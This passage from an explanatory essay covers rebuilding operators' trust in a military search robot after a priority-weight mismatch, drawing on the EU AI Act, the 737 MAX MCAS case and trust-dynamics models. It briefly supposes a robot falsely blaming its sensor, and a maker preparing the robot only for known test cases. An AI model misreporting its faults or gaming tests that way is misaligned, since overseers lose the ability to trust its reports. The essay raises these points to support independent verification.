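In the European Union, the AI Act will make some of these steps legal duties once its rules for high-risk systems apply. Article 13 requires the provider of such a system to give the organisations that use it instructions covering its purpose, accuracy and limitations. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think the system breaks the Act's rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and inform those organisations. Neither article requires providers to show operators a system's outcome weights. Annex IV does require technical documentation to explain what the developers designed the system to optimise, but that documentation is for regulators. The Act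 also exempts systems used only for military purposes and leaves most requirements for aircraft to aviation law, so the search robot and most cockpit equipment would fall outside these articles.

### Testing where the old and new priorities disagree

Suppose the engineers choose to raise the robot's weight to 0.8. Most test cases can't show whether they succeeded, because the old and new weights usually lead to the same advice. The table gives five cases, each with an injury loss of 10 points. The last column shows a robot whose engineers took a shortcut and programmed it to wait whenever the reading exceeds 25%.

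| Drone's reading | Loss from delay | Old weight (0.6) | New weight (0.8) | Shortcut (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | Go in | Go in | Go in |
| 30% | 10 | Go in | Wait | Wait |
| 60% | 10 | Go in | Wait | Wait |
| 90% | 10 | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 20% | 5 | Go in | Wait | Go in |

The readings of 30% and 60% show that the robot no longer behaves as if its weight were 0.6. Only the last case shows that it is weighing the losses. Halving the delay lowers the correct threshold to 12.5%, so at a reading of 20% a robot with a weight of 0.8 should wait, but a robot using the shortcut would send the soldier in.

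Lyons and colleagues propose something similar for military systems. They want testers to create situations in which a system's goals conflict, and then compare its behaviour with the principles its designers programmed into it. Users would also train with the system when communications are poor, to see how it behaves outside ideal conditions. They report no trial of this proposal.

The number of tests needed depends on the software. If it always gives the same advice for the same inputs, one pass per case is enough for that version. If its advice varies at random, 60 correct answers in a row still allow a contradiction rate of up to about 5%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 correct answers in a row. In the field, perhaps one building in 20 has a reading that separates the two weights, so 60 useful cases would take about 1,200 buildings, and most of the testing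 has to happen in simulation. If the software adapts its advice to the operator's trust, testers should also run each case with both trusting and distrustful simulated operators.

### Outside checks and retraining after the 737 MAX crashes

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how aviation regulators handled a machine that had behaved in ways its operators didn't expect. The case involved unexplained automation rather than a display of weights. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) improves the aircraft's handling in pitch, the up-and-down movement of its nose, at certain speeds and angles to the oncoming air, according to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020). Boeing's pilot manuals did not explain MCAS before the first of two fatal crashes, in October 2018. FlightGlobal reports that MCAS contributed to both crashes by responding to faulty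 data from a single sensor and pushing the nose down. Boeing at first defended the design, insisting that pilots could disable MCAS with an established procedure.

Like the soldier with the wrong display, pilots couldn't predict what the machine would do from what they had learned about it. But MCAS acted on false data, so the crashes are weak evidence of how its designers weighed one outcome against another.

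After the second crash, in March 2019, regulators grounded the aircraft. Wings Magazine reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set four conditions for its return. Investigators had to understand the two accidents well enough, EASA had to approve and mandate Boeing's design changes, EASA had to complete an independent review of the design, and crews had to be adequately trained.

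The US review found problems beyond MCAS. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25* lists six design issues from the final summary by the FAA, the US regulator, and only three of them concerned MCAS alone. One change, described in the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, rerouted the wires that run to the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, to meet the rules on keeping wires apart. Investigators of a priority mismatch have the same reason to look further, because a company that let one weight go out of date may have let others do the same.

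The FAA was checking an aircraft design it had already certified, so it commissioned a board of experts who had taken no part in the original certification. FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022) says they came from NASA, the US Air Force, the Volpe transport research centre and the FAA itself, and that the FAA addressed all their recommendations on the return to service before it lifted the grounding. EASA told reporters that it had run its own flight tests and simulator sessions. According to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021), EASA's director also said that a 2011 agreement with the US had gradually reduced EASA's involvement in projects the FAA approved, and that EASA would now take a more independent role.

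These reviews don't prove that outsiders find more faults, because nobody compared them with manufacturers. The argument for using outsiders is that a manufacturer that lowered a weight on purpose would benefit from calling it a software bug, while an outside investigator has less to gain from that claim. The investigator needs access to the robot's logs and design records to disprove it. Outsiders should also choose their own test cases, because a manufacturer that knows the cases in advance could prepare the robot for those alone.

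Pilots also had to learn how the corrected aircraft worked. The FAA required airlines to teach them about MCAS and have them practise responding to its failures in a simulator, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns*. Boeing's *Changes to the 737 MAX / Validation* says that pilots of varying experience from US and international airlines helped evaluate what the training needed to cover. This is sensible because a test pilot who has worked on a system for months is a poor judge of what will confuse someone new to it.

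Soldiers used to the search robot would have to unlearn what "go in" meant. Under the old weight, it meant that the risk was below 67%, and under the new one it means below 25%. An instructor could show a soldier the drone's reading, ask him to predict the robot's advice, and then reveal it, using mostly readings between 25% and 67%, where the advice has changed. Lyons and colleagues suggest giving trainees more help at first, withdrawing it as they improve, and asking them to explain why a system's behaviour departed from what was originally intended. They cite research showing that experts judge the trustworthiness of autonomous systems better than novices do. That supports training in general, but doesn't show how much practice someone who has learned the wrong weight would need.

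### Giving authority back in stages

When the FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020, airlines could not fly the 737 MAX immediately. AIN's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020) explains that the agency still had to approve each US operator's revised training. Before returning each aircraft to service, operators also had to test its angle-of-attack sensors and make a readiness flight. EASA promised to monitor the aircraft closely afterwards to detect problems early. These steps controlled which crews and aircraft could fly, but did not gradually increase what MCAS was allowed to do.

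The search robot could regain its authority more gradually. At first, it would record its advice without showing it to the soldiers, who would make their own decisions. Next, it would give advice that they could reject. It could then call the armoured robot without approval when the reading exceeded 67%, where the old and new weights lead to the same decision. In the last stage, it could also do so for readings between 25% and 67%. If it contradicted its stated weight even once without explanation, it would go back a stage. The stages are ordered by risk, but no experiment shows how long each should last.

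Webb and Hunt propose that a team also monitor people's trust during a mission, for example by tracking how often they override the robot or delegate tasks to it. In an experiment they describe, 22 people each worked with two robots in a space of about 200 square metres, with communications deliberately interrupted in one condition. Changes in people's trust correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most. One participant said that "once you've broken the trust, there is no trust".

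A measure like this could warn a commander that soldiers are about to stop using the robot. But the decision to give the robot more authority should depend on whether it passes the tests, not on this measure. Otherwise, a robot that falsely blamed its sensor could regain authority sooner than one that admitted to using the wrong weight. Webb and Hunt also include deliberately lowering trust when a robot's abilities don't suit the task, for example by warning people about its limits.

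### How quickly does trust return?

Even if the robot passes every test, soldiers may take a long time to trust it again. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, offer a simple way to calculate how trust changes with experience. They describe a person's trust by a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust). Two numbers determine its shape. The first, a, represents good experiences with the robot, and the second, b, represents bad ones. Expected trust is

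a/(a + b).

Each success adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount to b. The amounts differ between people, and for most people a failure adds more than a success.

In an invented example, a soldier starts with a = 20 and b = 5. Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 5 to b.

| | a | b | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 5 | 0.80 |
| After three failures | 20 | 20 | 0.50 |
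| After 20 successes | 40 | 20 | 0.67 |
| After 60 successes | 80 | 20 | 0.80 |

Three failures cut the operator's trust in the machine from 0.80 to 0.50. Restoring it takes 60 successes, though the first 20 recover more than half of the loss.

The 60 successes must come without another failure. For trust to stay at 0.80, a must be four times b, so each new failure, which adds 5 to b, requires 20 more successes. If the robot succeeds nine times out of ten, his trust will eventually settle at about 0.64. His trust will stay at 0.80 in the long run only if the robot fails no more than about once in 21 buildings.

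Failures reduce trust less when the soldier has long experience with the machine. If he had started with a = 200 and b = 50, his trust would also have been 0.80, but three failures would have lowered it only to about 0.75. He would still need 60 successes for his trust to return to 0.80.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who controlled four simulated drones while checking the drones' reports of threats. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model used the ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that, and predicted the rest with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. Most people's trust settled as they gained experience, as the model predicts, but some people's kept swinging up and down. Four people reported very low trust almost throughout, so a long run of successes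 may do little to raise some operators' trust.

Fixed steps are also a simplification. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, had 75 people identify pictures they had seen earlier, first alone and then with advice from an automated aid. Wrong advice lowered trust more if the person's final answer was also wrong. Correct advice raised trust more if the person's first answer had been wrong. So a soldier who wanted to go in, waited because the robot advised it, and then found a gunman inside would probably regain more trust than one who had meant to wait anyway.

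People can also recover their confidence much faster than in the invented example. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), 326 people watched videos of a robot and bet on whether it would succeed. After two videos of successes, 95% bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. Even those who had seen it fail rated its reliability above their starting level, though their average score was lower than the other participants' (3.88 against 4.58). One person who had seen a failure concluded that "the error from the first attempt has been resolved".

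That conclusion would be unsafe after a priority mismatch. Two successes at buildings with a 10% reading don't show how the robot behaves at 50%. The Beta model has the same weakness when researchers apply it to advice. Bhat and Shi count a success whenever the recommended action turned out at least as well as the alternative by the person's own weights. A robot that still used 0.6 could therefore collect 60 successes at easy buildings and regain the soldier's trust before anyone had corrected it.

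The model has no term for learning that someone misdescribed the machine. The soldier could learn this from a newspaper, without seeing the robot succeed or fail. He might then discount most of his earlier experience and start again from a = 2 and b = 2. His trust would be 0.50, as it was after the three failures, but now six successes would restore it to 0.80 and a single failure would cut it to 0.22. The same rating of 0.50 can therefore reflect either plenty of mixed evidence or almost none.

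The model also leaves out repairs because it assumes that the robot's ability stays constant, which Guo and Yang list as a limitation. Once engineers have corrected the weight and outsiders have confirmed the correction, the old contradictions are little help in predicting the robot's future advice, but they remain in b permanently. The model treats each result as a plain success or failure that the person sees at once. It also leaves out what colleagues say. *TIP* (2023) adds this, but assumes that colleagues report their trust truthfully.

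### Showing gains and losses

A soldier may therefore go on distrusting the robot after it deserves his trust again. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, suggests that showing operators the possible gains and losses could help. He draws on prospect theory, according to which people making risky choices feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. After a bad experience, an operator may reject a machine's advice even when the odds favour following it. Besides stating what it is doing, the machine could show the possible gains and losses, its reasoning, or the probability that its action will succeed. Rauffet proposes this for future research and has not tested it.

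Suppose the corrected search robot, which gives health a weight of 0.8, advises going in at a reading of 15%, but a soldier who was wounded last week wants to wait. The display shows an average loss of 1.2 for going in and 2 for waiting, which may persuade him that the advice is reasonable. But his own weight on health may now be 0.9, which would put his threshold at about 11% and make waiting the right choice for him. The display can't show whether his injury has distorted his judgement or changed his priorities.

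Showing the soldier the losses before the robot weights them would be safer. At a reading of 50%, going in loses an average of 5 health points and waiting loses 10 time points. The soldier can apply his own weights to these figures. If he gives health a weight of 0.8 and time 0.2, the losses become 4 and 2, so he should wait. If he uses 0.6 and 0.4, they become 3 and 4, so he should go in. He can also see which weights fit the robot's advice. If the screen shows only the weighted totals, he has to trust the robot's weighting, which was wrong before.

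The closest evidence comes from the treasure hunt, where seeing expected scores improved players' trust. But nothing had damaged that trust beforehand, and the players shared the assistant's goals. To test Rauffet's idea, researchers would have to show people a mismatch first, then compare using the display with simply correcting the weight.

A team may work well without full trust if people can easily check the robot. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), simulated teams recovering from a loss of trust completed 31% more work than the baseline teams, although their trust was 35% lower. The paper suggests that greater transparency let the simulated people verify the robots' actions directly. But they trusted the robots much less than the robots' performance justified. Real soldiers would probably spend time checking advice they could safely have followed,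 and each check takes longer on a dangerous street than in a simulation.
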